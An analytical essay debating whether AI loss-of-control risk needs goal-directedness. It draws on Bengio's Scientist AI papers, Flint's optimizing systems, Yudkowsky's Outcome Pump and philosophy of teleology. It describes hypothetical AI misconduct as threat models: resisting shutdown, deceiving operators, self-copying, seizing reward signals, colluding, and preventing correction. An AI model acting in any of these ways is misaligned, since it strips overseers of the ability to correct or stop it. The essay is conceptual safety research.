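# Does danger need goals? Whether processes that steer outcomes without a goal refute the claim or only use "goal" in another sense

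## The claim that danger needs goals, and what would refute it

In discussions of AI risk, "loss of control" means that people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system that works against their interests. In most accounts of how this could happen, the system has a goal, people stand in the way of it, and the system is capable enough to overcome their resistance. If a goal is necessary for this danger, a laboratory that could build a very capable system without goals would have a way to avoid it.

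Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, argues with Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that an AI system can pose the dangers of losing control only if it combines intelligence, the means to act and goal-directedness. Critics point to processes that push the world towards particular outcomes although nothing in them seems to hold a goal, such as natural selection, which produced eyes. Such cases may refute the claim, or Bengio and the critics may mean different things by "goal", in which case they have not yet disagreed.

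### Three conditions, with hedges

Bengio and colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts events without trying to change them. Drawing on work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark, they describe the agency such a system would lack as having three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. Affordances are the actions a system can take to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is aware but unable to move, has none on this account, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is, roughly, the drive to pursue goals, and it raises most of the problems.

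They then claim that an AI system "requires all three of these properties" to pose the dangers they have described. They infer that removing any one property would "mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk".

That conclusion is weaker than the premise allows. If each of the dangers requires all three properties, then removing one property removes all of the dangers, not just most of them. The most likely reason for the weaker wording is that the pillars come in degrees, so an engineer lowers a system's goal-directedness rather than eliminating it. Bengio and colleagues restrict two pillars in their own design, goals and affordances, and they give the graded nature of agency as one reason for this redundancy. Whatever the reason for the wording, they make a strict claim about what danger requires and a cautious one about what removing a goal would achieve, so evidence could refute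 the first without refuting the second.

Both claims concern AI systems. A virus or an asteroid can kill many people without a goal, and the 2025 paper does not imply otherwise. The claims also concern the particular dangers that Bengio and colleagues describe: AI agents that resist shutdown, deceive their operators, manipulate leaders and voters, break into computers, copy themselves, seize control of their own reward signal and collude with one another. In the worst case, people irreversibly lose control and perhaps die out.

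Some of these descriptions already include a goal. Bengio and colleagues define deception as the ability to mislead in order to achieve one's goals, so deception in this sense needs a goal by definition. At one point they write that all three pillars must be present for "dangerous agency". This is also true by definition, because they call an entity agentic only when it has all three. The claim that danger needs goals has content only if the danger is described by its result, which is that people permanently lose control to an AI system, by whatever route.

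The goal need not be wicked. Bengio and colleagues stress that their scenarios do not involve villains, and point to the many species that humans are driving to extinction without intending to. An AI system that ruined humanity as a side effect of a harmless-sounding project would fit the claim, because it would still have a goal.

### What Bengio and colleagues mean by a goal

Bengio and colleagues start from decision theory, where a rational agent is one that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose whatever action had the highest expected value. An observer can check from the outside whether an agent acts this way. They describe their own notion of goal-directedness as related, but it also refers to what is inside the agent, namely its drive to pursue goals and its capacity for holding preferences about its environment. More precisely, a goal-directed agent "breaks an a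 priori symmetry by preferring one environmental outcome to another", other things being equal.

Chess, their first example, illustrates the symmetry. The rules define winning and losing but do not make either one better. A programmer could reverse the sign of a strong chess program's evaluations, and it would then play skilfully to lose. The original program's preference for winning breaks the symmetry, and for Bengio and colleagues this makes it goal-directed. They add that the choice between a goal and its negation is arbitrary, so a system needs a persistent state to record which was chosen.

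Their other, harder example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as scans with and without a tumour. Engineers often train classifiers on log likelihood, which scores a classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Bengio and colleagues say that such a classifier is not goal-directed, because its objective is "a natural consequence of making observations", but that one that "artificially places twice as much weight on one class" does have a preference.

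This preference is slight. Let *q* be the true probability that a scan shows a tumour, and *s* the probability the classifier reports. Under plain log likelihood, the best report is *s* = *q*. If tumours count double, the best report maximises 2*q* ln *s* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 2*q*/(1 + *q*). A scan with a 40% chance of showing a tumour then gets a report of 57%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the general rule that such a report reaches the usual cutoff of one half when *q* = *w*₀/(*w*₀ + *w*₁), where *w*₁ is the weight on the favoured class and *w*₀ the weight on the other. Doubling the weight on tumours moves that point from one half down to one third.

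The "environmental outcome" that this classifier prefers is hard to name. It does nothing to cause tumours in patients. At most it prefers false alarms to missed tumours, which is a preference about its own mistakes.

A further difficulty is that whether a program has a preference depends on where it came from. Suppose an engineer left the scoring rule alone and put a second copy of every tumour scan into the training set. This would give the same total score, and so the same best classifier, as counting each tumour scan twice in the scoring rule. An engineer would also arrive at that classifier by training on honest data from another hospital, with the same kinds of scan, where the odds of a tumour really are twice as high. The same program therefore has a preference if it came from the doctored data but none if it came from the second hospital. Bengio and colleagues could reply that a preference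 is always relative to a baseline, and that the program's reported odds of a tumour exceed what the evidence supports at the first hospital but match it at the second. That reply seems fair, but it means that nobody could tell whether the program has a goal by studying the program alone.

The definition therefore combines criteria about behaviour, internal state and history, and a system could meet some without meeting the others. "Acts as though" concerns behaviour. On the easiest reading, so does breaking the symmetry, since an observer can see which outcome a system brings about when several are open to it. The persistent state is inside the system, as presumably is the "thinking" that Bengio and colleagues take from Hamlet's remark that nothing is good or bad except that thinking makes it so. "Artificially" concerns the system's history.

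Two terms distinguish the main readings. A system has an outcome as its *behavioural goal* if we can best predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues that outcome, whatever is inside the system. A *represented goal* is an inner state that stands for an outcome and guides behaviour towards it. A chess program that searches through lines of play and scores the resulting positions by how close they are to a win plausibly has both. Bengio and colleagues also mention neural networks that propose a chess move at once, without any search. If such a network plays well, it has the behavioural goal of winning, but its good play does not show whether it has a represented goal, because that depends on its internal workings.

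### How the wording changed in 2026

Bengio is now co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing the Scientist AI, and its researchers have since reworded the position. In their overview, *The Scientist AI: Safe by Design, by Not Desiring*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep the pillars, the broken symmetry, the chess program and both classifiers. They no longer call the choice of goal arbitrary, but describe it as a choice between a goal and "plausible alternatives to it". They also drop the persistent inner state from the definition, which makes it depend more on behaviour. Persistence returns later in the overview, where they argue that a randomly initialised network is unlikely to have a persistent goal by luck.

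The claim is also softer. Fornasiere and colleagues start from the idea that removing any one pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks". Their reason is that an intelligent system with vast affordances but no goal-directedness "has no reason to use those ...".

The claim depends heavily on that sentence, which is open to attack. A ball on a hillside has no reason to go in any particular direction, in the sense in which agents have reasons, but it still rolls downhill. Similarly, a very capable system without goals might *steer* even if it has no reason to, where steering means making one small class of outcomes much more likely than it would otherwise be, from many starting points. The claim holds only if such a system would not steer, and its lack of a reason to do so doesn't establish that.

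In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues focus even more closely on behaviour. They trace the worry to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They concede that it is hard to be sure of intention, so they look instead for a statistical signature, in which a system reliably produces an outcome that "unaimed behavior would reach only with vanishing probability". They define a dangerous predictor purely by its effects, as one that would cause a given harm with more than a threshold probability even behind a safety filter. They set aside human misuse and harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

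A signature is evidence of intention, not a definition of it, so none of this contradicts the 2025 paper. But natural selection arguably leaves the same signature, since chance alone would practically never assemble an eye. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press statement on the same work, still uses the vocabulary of inner wants, describing an agent as something that tries to change the world "to get what it wants".

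### What a counterexample must show

A single X without Y refutes a claim of the form "no X without Y". To refute this one, a critic has to produce an AI system that poses the dangers and has no goal, or show convincingly that someone could build one. A worked-out design would be enough, because "requires" covers possible systems as well as existing ones.

A counterexample must be dangerous in the relevant way. A faulty dam controller that drowns a town does not qualify, because its operators can still switch it off and repair it, and nobody has lost control of the future. A counterexample should also have intelligence and affordances, so that only the missing goal is at issue. This is not strictly necessary, since any AI system that posed the dangers without a goal would refute the claim. But if a dangerous system lacked both intelligence and a goal, it would be unclear which of the two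 conditions had failed, and defenders of the claim could reply that the harm was an ordinary accident.

Finally, the system must lack a goal in the sense that the claim uses, and the critic has to look at the whole system. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that a user could turn their predictor into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent with some goal would do next, and then carries out the answers. The predictor and the program together have a goal even if the predictor alone has none, so a critic who cited only the predictor would have left out part of the system.

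If natural selection has no goal, it shows that steering is possible without one. But natural selection is not an AI system, so to refute the claim a critic must also argue that an AI system could steer in a similar way, and dangerously. Even that would not refute the softer wording of 2026, because removing goals can reduce a risk substantially and still leave some of it. To refute that wording, the critic would need to show that systems without goals are about as dangerous as equally capable systems with them.

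### One word, two meanings

Equivocation is the fault of an argument that seems valid only because a word changes meaning between its steps. For example, things that are free cost nothing; Norway has a free press; so Norwegian newspapers cost nothing. Both premises are true but the conclusion is false, because "free" means "without charge" in the first premise and "without censorship" in the second. The test is to keep one meaning throughout. If "free" always means "without charge", the premise about Norway is false, and if it always means "without censorship", the premise about cost is false.

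The dispute over goals has the same shape, with a letter to mark each use of the word:

1. An AI system can pose the dangers of losing control only if it has a goal (A).
2. Natural selection steers without a goal (B).
3. An AI system could steer as natural selection does, with enough intelligence and affordances to pose those dangers.
4. So an AI system without a goal (C) could pose the dangers, and the opening claim is false.

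If "goal" means a represented goal at A, B and C, then natural selection plausibly has none. The critics then have a counterexample if, and only if, an AI system could steer outcomes without a represented goal, as natural selection does, and be dangerous.

If "goal" instead means a behavioural goal throughout, natural selection may well have one, since we can predict many of its products by supposing that it pursues reproductive success. In that case the refutation fails. But if whatever steers thereby has a goal, "danger needs goals" means roughly "danger needs steering". Few critics would deny this weaker claim, and it is less useful to an engineer, because finding no represented goal inside a system would no longer show that the system is safe.

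If Bengio means a behavioural goal at A and the critic means a represented goal at B, the argument uses "goal" in two senses, and Bengio and the critic could both be right. One way to avoid the ambiguity is to drop the word, as Alex Flint does when he defines an "optimizing system" as a physical system that tends towards a small set of configurations despite disturbances.

### Five cases

Any definition of a goal has to give some verdict on each of the following.

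- A ball released anywhere on the slopes of a valley rolls down and comes to rest at the bottom. Gravity and the shape of the ground explain its path completely, and nothing in the ball stands for the place where it stops.
- A thermostat turns a heater on when a room is colder than a set temperature and off when the room is warmer. It makes up for open windows and cold nights without any model of either, and a person can change where the room ends up by turning a dial.
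- Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread when their bearers leave more offspring than others do. It has no foresight, and over many generations it produces organs that look designed for a purpose.
- A forecaster publishes predictions that people act on, so that a forecast of a bank's failure can send depositors running and bring the failure about. The forecaster may care only about accuracy, or may be a program trained under what LawZero calls consequence invariance, which means that the real-world effects of its forecasts never feed back into what it learns.
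- A robot that plans stores a description of an outcome, uses a model of its surroundings to work out which actions lead there, and carries them out. It has a goal on the behavioural and the representational reading alike, so a definition that denied it one would be too narrow to be of use.

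## The case for a real counterexample: processes that converge on an outcome without a goal

Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, gives the critics their strongest position because he explains steering without the word "goal". In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), he asks what a computer program solving an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house, and he answers only in terms of how physical systems change over time.

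### Flint's definition

According to Flint, an optimizing system tends to move into a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, its basin of attraction. It keeps moving towards the same target configurations if something disturbs it on the way.

The system here is everything involved in the process. In the house example, that means the builders, their food, the materials and the blueprint, all inside a closed chamber. The target configurations are those in which the materials form the house on the blueprint. If an intruder takes down some walls at night, the builders put them up again the next day. In the definition, "target" means only the states in which the system tends to end up, although the word suggests that somebody is aiming.

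Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by minimising (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is √2 and positive on either side of it. The program uses gradient descent, repeatedly calculating the slope of the function at its current estimate and moving the estimate a little way downhill. The slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), so with a step size of 0.05 each new estimate is *x* − 0.2*x*(*x*² − 2). Starting from *x* = 1, the program produces 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, and later estimates get closer to √2, which is about 1.41421.

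Suppose someone now uses a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 2.0. The next step gives 2 − 0.2 × 2 × (4 − 2), which is 1.2, and the program then goes through 1.334 and 1.393 again. Most software does not recover like this. If someone overwrote a variable that a web server was using, the server would probably crash or return the wrong page.

Flint treats every number the computer can store as a possible starting estimate, which is too broad for this function and step size. Any estimate above 0 and below about 2.64 leads to √2. An estimate of 3 leads to −1.2 and then to the other root, −√2, while an estimate of 4 leads to −7.2, then to 64.6, and then to numbers that grow without limit. This doesn't undermine the definition, and it illustrates Flint's remark that every basin of attraction has an edge and that a system pushed over it "dies".

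One reader replied that the third part of the definition adds nothing to the other two, since a disturbed system that is still inside its basin is just starting again from a different state. That seems right, as long as the description of the system includes everything that affects where it ends up. Without the third part, an optimizing system is almost the same as what mathematicians call a system with an attractor, a set of states that the system settles into over time. Flint acknowledges this similarity, which causes problems for him later.

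### What passes and what fails

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system. Its basin of attraction is the set of positions on the slopes, and its target configuration is rest at the bottom. A push while it is rolling doesn't change where it stops.

A tree is another example. Flint imagines one in a sealed region of soil and air a hundred metres across. Almost every possible arrangement of the atoms in that region is a shapeless gas. A tiny fraction contain a living seed or tree, and these make up the basin of attraction. An even smaller fraction contain a tree that has grown as large as it can, and these are the target configurations. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree ends up with a different shape but still reaches its full size. Flint notes that the tree can sprout a new trunk even if someone cuts through the old one.

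Billiard balls in motion fail the test. They do come to rest, but moving one of them along the way changes where they all stop, so there is no small set of arrangements that the table reaches regardless. A satellite fails for a different reason. A nudge does not throw it into chaos, but puts it into a slightly different orbit, and nothing brings it back to the old one. (Flint slips on this point later in the essay, where he offers a satellite in orbit as an example of a loop that a system settles into. An ideal satellite doesn't settle into an orbit; it stays in whichever one it has.)

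Another reader showed that both verdicts depend on how one describes the system. On a table without friction, where balls lose no energy when they collide, nearly every ball would eventually drop into a pocket and stay there. So the table has target configurations if friction counts as an outside disturbance, but not if it counts as part of the table. Likewise, from a great many starting low orbits, drag from the thin air brings a real satellite down, and it ends as wreckage on the ground. If the satellite has thrusters that hold it on course, it converges on the chosen orbit instead.

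Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) uses the bottle cap as a counterexample to the view that a thing optimizes an outcome if the outcome would be much less likely without it. Water is far likelier to stay in a bottle that has a cap on, yet it seems absurd to say that the cap is optimizing anything. Flint's definition sensibly excludes the cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle only if the water is already there, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the set of target configurations, and a molecule outside the bottle shows no tendency to go back in.

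However, requiring the basin to be larger than the target creates a problem. An AI system that guards a chessboard, keeping every piece on its square but stopping for good once someone moves one, would seem to fail this requirement for the same reason as the cap. Flint could reply that the guard, unlike the cap, does converge on something smaller, because it turns situations in which a hand is reaching for the board into situations in which no hand is.

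### Robustness, duality and retargetability

One of Flint's three ways of comparing optimizing systems is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how severe, while still converging. The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or speed changes, but a wall across the slope will stop it, and so will reshaping the ball into a cube. If Flint adds a robot to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the wall. He therefore sees no sharp line between systems that optimize and systems that don't, only a gradual increase in the range of disturbances they can absorb.

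Duality is the degree to which the part of a system that does the optimizing can be separated from the part being optimized. A robot that moves a vase is highly dual, since the robot is the engine and the vase is the object. A tree is not highly dual, and Flint rejects two candidates for its engine. Natural selection may explain how trees came to exist, but it does not make a particular tree grow. DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and damage to the copy in one cell hardly affects the tree.

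Flint treats Filan's other puzzle the same way. A person whose liver fails will soon stop earning, so on some definitions the liver optimizes that person's bank balance. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that there may be no fact about which part does the optimizing, just as there is no fact about whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting".

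Retargetability is how easily a tiny change to a system makes it converge on a different outcome just as reliably. Flipping one sign in the robot's code could make it push the ball to the highest point in the valley instead of the lowest. Without the robot, redirecting the ball would require reshaping the valley. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. A thermostat is easy to retarget by turning its dial. One reader pointed out that tampering with its temperature sensor also works, but that tampering with the equipment that carries out its commands is a much less convenient way to get a new stable temperature.

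Flipping the sign is the same operation that Bengio and colleagues imagine performing on their chess program. Their idea of a preference that breaks a symmetry is therefore close to retargetability, and on that understanding the robot has a goal and the ball does not. Flint and Bengio may disagree less about which systems have goals than about whether a system needs a goal to reshape the world.

### Optimizing without being an agent

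Flint claims that optimizing systems are a wider class than goal-directed agents. He places them within a scheme from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued that most economically important AI systems are services, not agents. A network that recognises faces is an intelligent system but not an optimizing one. A tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, while a robot that carries a ball to a chosen place is both.

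Flint never defines a goal-directed agent, so the claim rests on his examples, and the tree is a weaker one than it looks. One reader objected that a tree presumably has to track its surroundings to some extent, and that the lack of a separate engine does not show that the tree as a whole isn't an agent. The way roots grow towards water might support this objection. The ball is a safer example because it plainly has no represented goal.

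The definition also leaves open whether a system has a goal. The house-builders clearly have goals, and they meet the definition as easily as the ball does. Flint asks whether a tree can really optimize without intending anything, suggests that people expect a central mind because they project their picture of themselves onto the world, and then sets the question aside. A critic who wants an example of steering without a represented goal has to show that a particular system meets the definition and also know enough about its internals to rule out such a goal.

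### Measuring steering in bits

Twelve years before Flint, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a way to measure how much a process steers. His *Optimization* (2008) starts by listing all the possible outcomes and ranking them by preference. Dividing the number of outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one by the total gives the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that chance. Twenty bits means that a random pick would do at least as well about one time in a million.

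The square-root program is a small example. If the possible estimates are the numbers from 0 to 2, all equally likely, they can be ranked by their distance from √2. The starting estimate of 1 is off by 0.414, and 41% of the range is at least as close, which gives 1.3 bits. After four steps the estimate is 1.410, which is off by 0.0046. Only 1/216 of the range is at least as close, which gives 7.8 bits, so the four steps added about 6.5 bits.

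Hitting √2 exactly would score infinitely many bits. *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) accepts the same result for numbers between 0 and 1, on the grounds that landing exactly on the best of infinitely many values would be infinitely surprising.

The recipe needs a preference ranking, but its arithmetic doesn't require the process to have a goal. Yudkowsky intends the ranking to belong to the process, at least implicitly, yet the arithmetic works with any ranking, including one that an observer makes up. The problem is that any outcome scores well on a ranking that puts it first. For example, any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has about a one in a billion chance of occurring, so whichever sequence comes up would score well if an observer ranked it first.

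Yudkowsky's remedy in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) is to suppose a preference only when doing so makes events easier to predict or shorter to describe, even after counting the complexity the supposition adds. For example, a chess player can predict that the computer Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves, so it is useful to suppose that Deep Blue prefers winning. There is no such benefit for a coin that always lands heads, because "the coin always lands heads" is already as short as "the coin wants to land heads". This test is a version of the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, and the goals it attributes are behavioural. Flint avoids the problem by looking at whether a system recovers from disturbances instead of how improbable its final state is.

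### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky also imagined a device that steers without planning. The Outcome Pump resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its user specifies heads and tosses a coin, the user will see heads. The Pump can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. If it has a 99% chance of resetting after heads and a 1% chance after tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The Pump has no mind and doesn't search for a way to reach the outcome. It breaks down if the outcome is too unlikely.

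The bits indicate how many resets an outcome needs on average. A process that reran events until they came out right would need two attempts on average to get heads and about a million to get a twenty-bit outcome, and each further bit doubles the number. Planning is a way to avoid making so many attempts. Without a time machine, a process that steers by trial alone has to go through a great many trials, as natural selection has over billions of years.

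In the story, a wheelchair user wants to get their mother out of a burning building. The Pump can't understand that wish, so the user gives it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. To prevent outcomes that the user would regret, the device has an Emergency Regret Button and resets almost every future in which somebody presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them.

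That last detail is the most useful part of the story for the critics. The machine has no plans and no fear of being switched off, yet it prevents its owner from correcting it, because a future in which the owner dies satisfies the rule as well as one in which the owner is content. Yudkowsky was writing about how much of human morality a safe wish would have to contain, and in 2024 he added a note stressing that the example is not about AI. The mechanism is still a clear case of resistance to correction without planning.

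The device in the story is a poor example of resistance without a goal. The user enters a description of an outcome, and the device checks events against that description to determine whether time resets. The description seems to be a represented goal, so the story shows that steering can occur without planning, but not that it can occur without a goal.

The danger also depends on the wording of the rule. One reader of the essay observed that rerunning events until a condition holds samples from the ways it could have come about anyway, so the Pump tends to produce the most probable one. If the condition were only that the mother is alive and outside, a lucky escape might well be more likely than anything sinister.

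### Does every attractor count?

The most common complaint about Flint's definition is that it counts too many things as optimizing systems. If you heat one end of a metal bar and then leave it alone, its temperature evens out. This happens from any initial pattern of temperatures that doesn't vaporize the bar, and it happens again if someone warms the middle. The bar therefore seems to have a basin of attraction and a single target configuration. More generally, the second law of thermodynamics implies that closed systems drift towards disorder, so perhaps every closed system is an optimizing system under this definition.

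Flint anticipates the general form of this worry when he discusses the universe as a whole. Nearly all possible arrangements of its particles are close to maximum disorder, so the supposed target is almost as large as the basin, and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. The same reply works for the bar, since nearly all the ways of distributing its energy among its atoms give it an even temperature.

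Unfortunately, the reply also excludes the tree. A tree gives off heat as it grows, and more microscopic arrangements are compatible with a full-grown tree and its waste heat than with a seed and its nutrients. Daniel C explains why this must be so in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states of a sealed system can never turn into the same state later, which means the system can't funnel many exact states into a few. Only part of a system can do that, by passing the disorder on to something else. A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a valley because its energy warms the ground and the air, which in principle retain a trace of where it started.

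Flint therefore has to describe his systems coarsely, by the ball's position or the tree's shape, and ignore the heat. But the metal bar also converges if it is described coarsely, by its temperature. I can find no natural way of counting that includes the tree and excludes the bar.

The best response is probably to accept that the bar is an optimizer. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, holds that systems with attractors are optimizers and that agents are the more interesting kind. Accepting this doesn't weaken the critics' premise about steering, since it gives them more examples of convergence without a represented goal. But it does mean that we can't quickly infer that something is worth worrying about from the fact that it is an optimizing system. A bar recovers from changes of temperature and from little else, and no tiny change to it would make it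 settle on a different pattern.

A related objection is that a system's measured optimization power depends on how we describe its configurations. Suppose we add thirty dummy variables to the description, each either 0 or 1, and a rule that sets them all to 0 at every step. The basin of attraction is now about a billion times larger and the target is the same size as before, so the system appears to have gained thirty bits of optimization power, even though it is doing nothing more difficult.

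Flint's requirement that systems be physical rules out variables that exist only on paper, but not thirty real memory cells in a computer that keeps clearing them. The reader who raised the objection suggested choosing the simplest adequate description, but conceded that people with different ideas of simplicity would still get different answers. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes a similar choice explicit by assuming a default distribution, which is how likely each outcome would be if nobody acted or if some standard action took place. Steering also needs such a baseline, since it means making outcomes likelier than they would otherwise be. The amount of steering therefore depends partly on the baseline, although building a house counts as steering under any reasonable one, because a house would not assemble itself.

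Other readers complained that the definition leaves out too much. For example, a program can minimise (*x* − 3)² by setting the slope, 2(*x* − 3), to zero and solving for *x*, which gives 3 in one step. The program has plainly solved an optimization problem, but it keeps no running estimate that someone could overwrite, and it does not correct the answer if someone changes it afterwards.

One defender of Flint replied that the memory cell that will hold the answer could contain anything beforehand and contains 3 afterwards, so the program does have a basin and a target. The objector pointed out that this reasoning makes every deterministic program with an output an optimizing system, and the defender more or less agreed. Running the program in a loop would make it correct later interference, but that would be a different program. Flint called the case fascinating and said he would like to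 write a post about it.

A better answer is that a solver on its own changes very little in the world. If a factory adjusts its machines according to the solver's answers, the factory and the solver together may be an optimizing system, much as a predictor becomes part of an agent when another program carries out its suggestions. This preserves Flint's definition as an account of steering, but a safety engineer can't rely on the definition to show that a component is safe. A program could work out a disastrous plan in one pass without counting as an optimizing system, and somebody could then act on the plan.

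Filan hoped for a definition of optimization that refers to a system's internal workings, so that an engineer could tell whether a program is an optimizer without running it. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

### From steering to danger

Flint defines steering without mentioning goals, and at least one system that meets the definition, the ball, has no represented goal. This gives the critics the premise they most needed, but it does not show that such steering could be dangerous in the way Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

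Yudkowsky's *Optimization* gives the critics some support. It argues that the idea of a powerful optimization process is enough to discuss an AI system that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a system wipes out humanity, Yudkowsky says, it is no comfort to call it mechanical and "not really intelligent", because "you are still dead". Calling it goalless would be no comfort either. But the argument starts with a system that is already powerful enough to wipe out humanity, so it leaves open whether a system could become that powerful without a goal.

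In Flint's terms, people lose control of an optimizing system when it recovers from their attempts to stop it. By that standard, his goalless examples are easy to control. A person can stop the ball with a spade, and a heater at one end of the metal bar will keep its temperature uneven for as long as the heater runs. The square-root program recovers when someone overwrites its estimate, but not when someone closes it. The systems in his essay that get round unfamiliar obstacles are the robot, the builders and a dog on its way to its water bowl, and most people would say that all of these have goals. This pattern favours Bengio, but only weakly, because Flint picked his examples to explain a definition.

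The tree is the critics' most promising example. Flint remarks that no machine can recover from dismemberment as a tree can, and he connects robots' fragility with their duality, meaning that a separate part does the steering. Flipping a single bit in the wrong place may disable a robot, whereas a tree has no engine to disable. A system without a separate steering part may also lack a place for an off switch. But people can still kill a tree with a saw and weedkiller, because it doesn't change its methods when they change theirs. The critics need a process that adapts to people's countermeasures without representing a goal.

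## Goals as inner representations of an outcome

The critics' argument is strongest if "goal" means a represented goal, an inner state that stands for an outcome and guides behaviour towards it. Philosophers and psychologists adopted this definition for reasons unrelated to AI, and their arguments are relevant to how much internal structure a system needs to have a goal in this sense.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

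In the 1940s some scientists hoped to define purpose without mentioning minds. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a goal, and described reaching a goal as coming into a definite relation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship fits this description.

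Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher, objected in *Thoughts on teleology* (1959) that a cat can crouch at a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat is waiting for a mouse just as it would if one were there, so its goal can't be a relation to an actual mouse. Okasha makes the same point in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) with the example of a salmon that swims home to a stream that has dried up.

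Whatever directs the cat therefore seems to be inside the cat. An inner state can be about a mouse even when there is no mouse, just as a person can search for a letter that somebody has already burned. This view also removes an old puzzle about how purpose could let a future event explain present behaviour. Catching a mouse later can't cause the cat to crouch now, but a present state that represents catching one can.

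Scheffler's argument does not rule out defining goals by behaviour. Someone who prefers that definition can reply that the cat would pounce if a mouse came out, and that this disposition is its goal. Okasha concedes that appeals to hypothetical behaviour may help, but he still thinks it better to refer openly to what is inside the animal, because observed behaviour fits too many different goals and similar projects in philosophy have gone badly. These reasons make his preference reasonable but do not prove that a behavioural definition must fail.

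The argument is a problem for anyone who equates a goal with one of Flint's target configurations, because a room with an empty mousehole never reaches the configuration in which the cat has a mouse in its paws. It does not count against behavioural goals, because an observer may still predict the cat best by supposing that it is pursuing a mouse it wrongly believes to be there.

Definitions based on behaviour also tend to count too many systems as goal-directed. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau traces the philosopher Ernest Nagel's attempts to exclude a marble that always returns to the bottom of a bowl. One proposal along Nagel's lines required at least two independent forces to restore the system to its goal. Bedau's counterexample is a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath it. Gravity and magnetism both pull the pendulum back, but it has no more of a goal than it would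 without the magnet.

Bedau's own solution is that behaviour has a goal only if it benefits something or somebody meant it to. This suits the dispute about AI badly, because an AI system that drifted into harming everyone, to nobody's benefit and against its builders' intentions, would not count as pursuing that harm, however cleverly it brought the harm about. Requiring an inner representation of the outcome avoids this problem and still excludes the marble and the pendulum, because nothing in either of them represents the place where it comes to rest.

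### What makes an inner state a goal

Andrew Woodfield, a British philosopher, gave a full version of the view in his book *Teleology* (1976). He held that, in the central cases, an animal acts for the sake of an outcome when it wants the outcome and believes the action will help bring it about. He then extended the idea to any process that results from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is clearly a process with a goal, although nothing in the tadpole's genes resembles a desire or a belief.

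Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole but draws a different lesson. If biological processes with supposed goals have anything in common, he thinks it is most likely an inner state that represents the end point and helps to produce it. If they don't share such a state, we should conclude that people project goals onto some of them. He points out that humans often pursue a goal erratically or give it up, so their behaviour may not look much like a thermostat's steady corrections, but we still count it as goal-directed because of what is in their heads.

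Okasha says the representation need not be conscious. In the simple mechanism he describes, a system has a state that represents the goal, compares the goal with how things are, and then changes how things are. Some animal behaviour works like this.

To count as a goal, an inner state must also guide behaviour because of what it stands for. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if she had sung nonsense. An inner state could likewise stand for an outcome and cause movements without its content making any difference to them.

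Dretske's answer relies on learning. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs only when food is near, and reaching at those moments brings a reward. Learning then gives that state control over reaching because the state indicates food. Dretske treats a desire as a state that makes a particular outcome rewarding and so determines which movements learning strengthens. The content of these states therefore helps to explain the behaviour. This is a high standard, because when evolution or an engineer has fixed the connection in advance, the content explains why the device is wired that way but not what the device itself learned to do.

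### Rats that no longer want the food

Psychologists needed a way to detect such states in animals that can't report them. One rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it. Another may press because earlier rewards linked the sight of the lever directly to pressing, with no thought of food. The two rats behave alike as long as the food keeps coming.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated these explanations in 1981 with a method now called outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. Then they removed the lever and made each rat ill after it ate one of the foods, until it refused that food. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. Finally, Adams and Dickinson returned the lever but delivered no food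 at all. The rats that had turned against the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

The last stage has to withhold food because the experience of pressing and getting the unpleasant food could have weakened even a habit. Without food, a rat can respond to the change only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now repellent. A direct link between lever and pressing contains no information about the food, so a new dislike of the food can't affect it. The free food serves as a control, since all the rats had been ill and differed only in which food they disliked.

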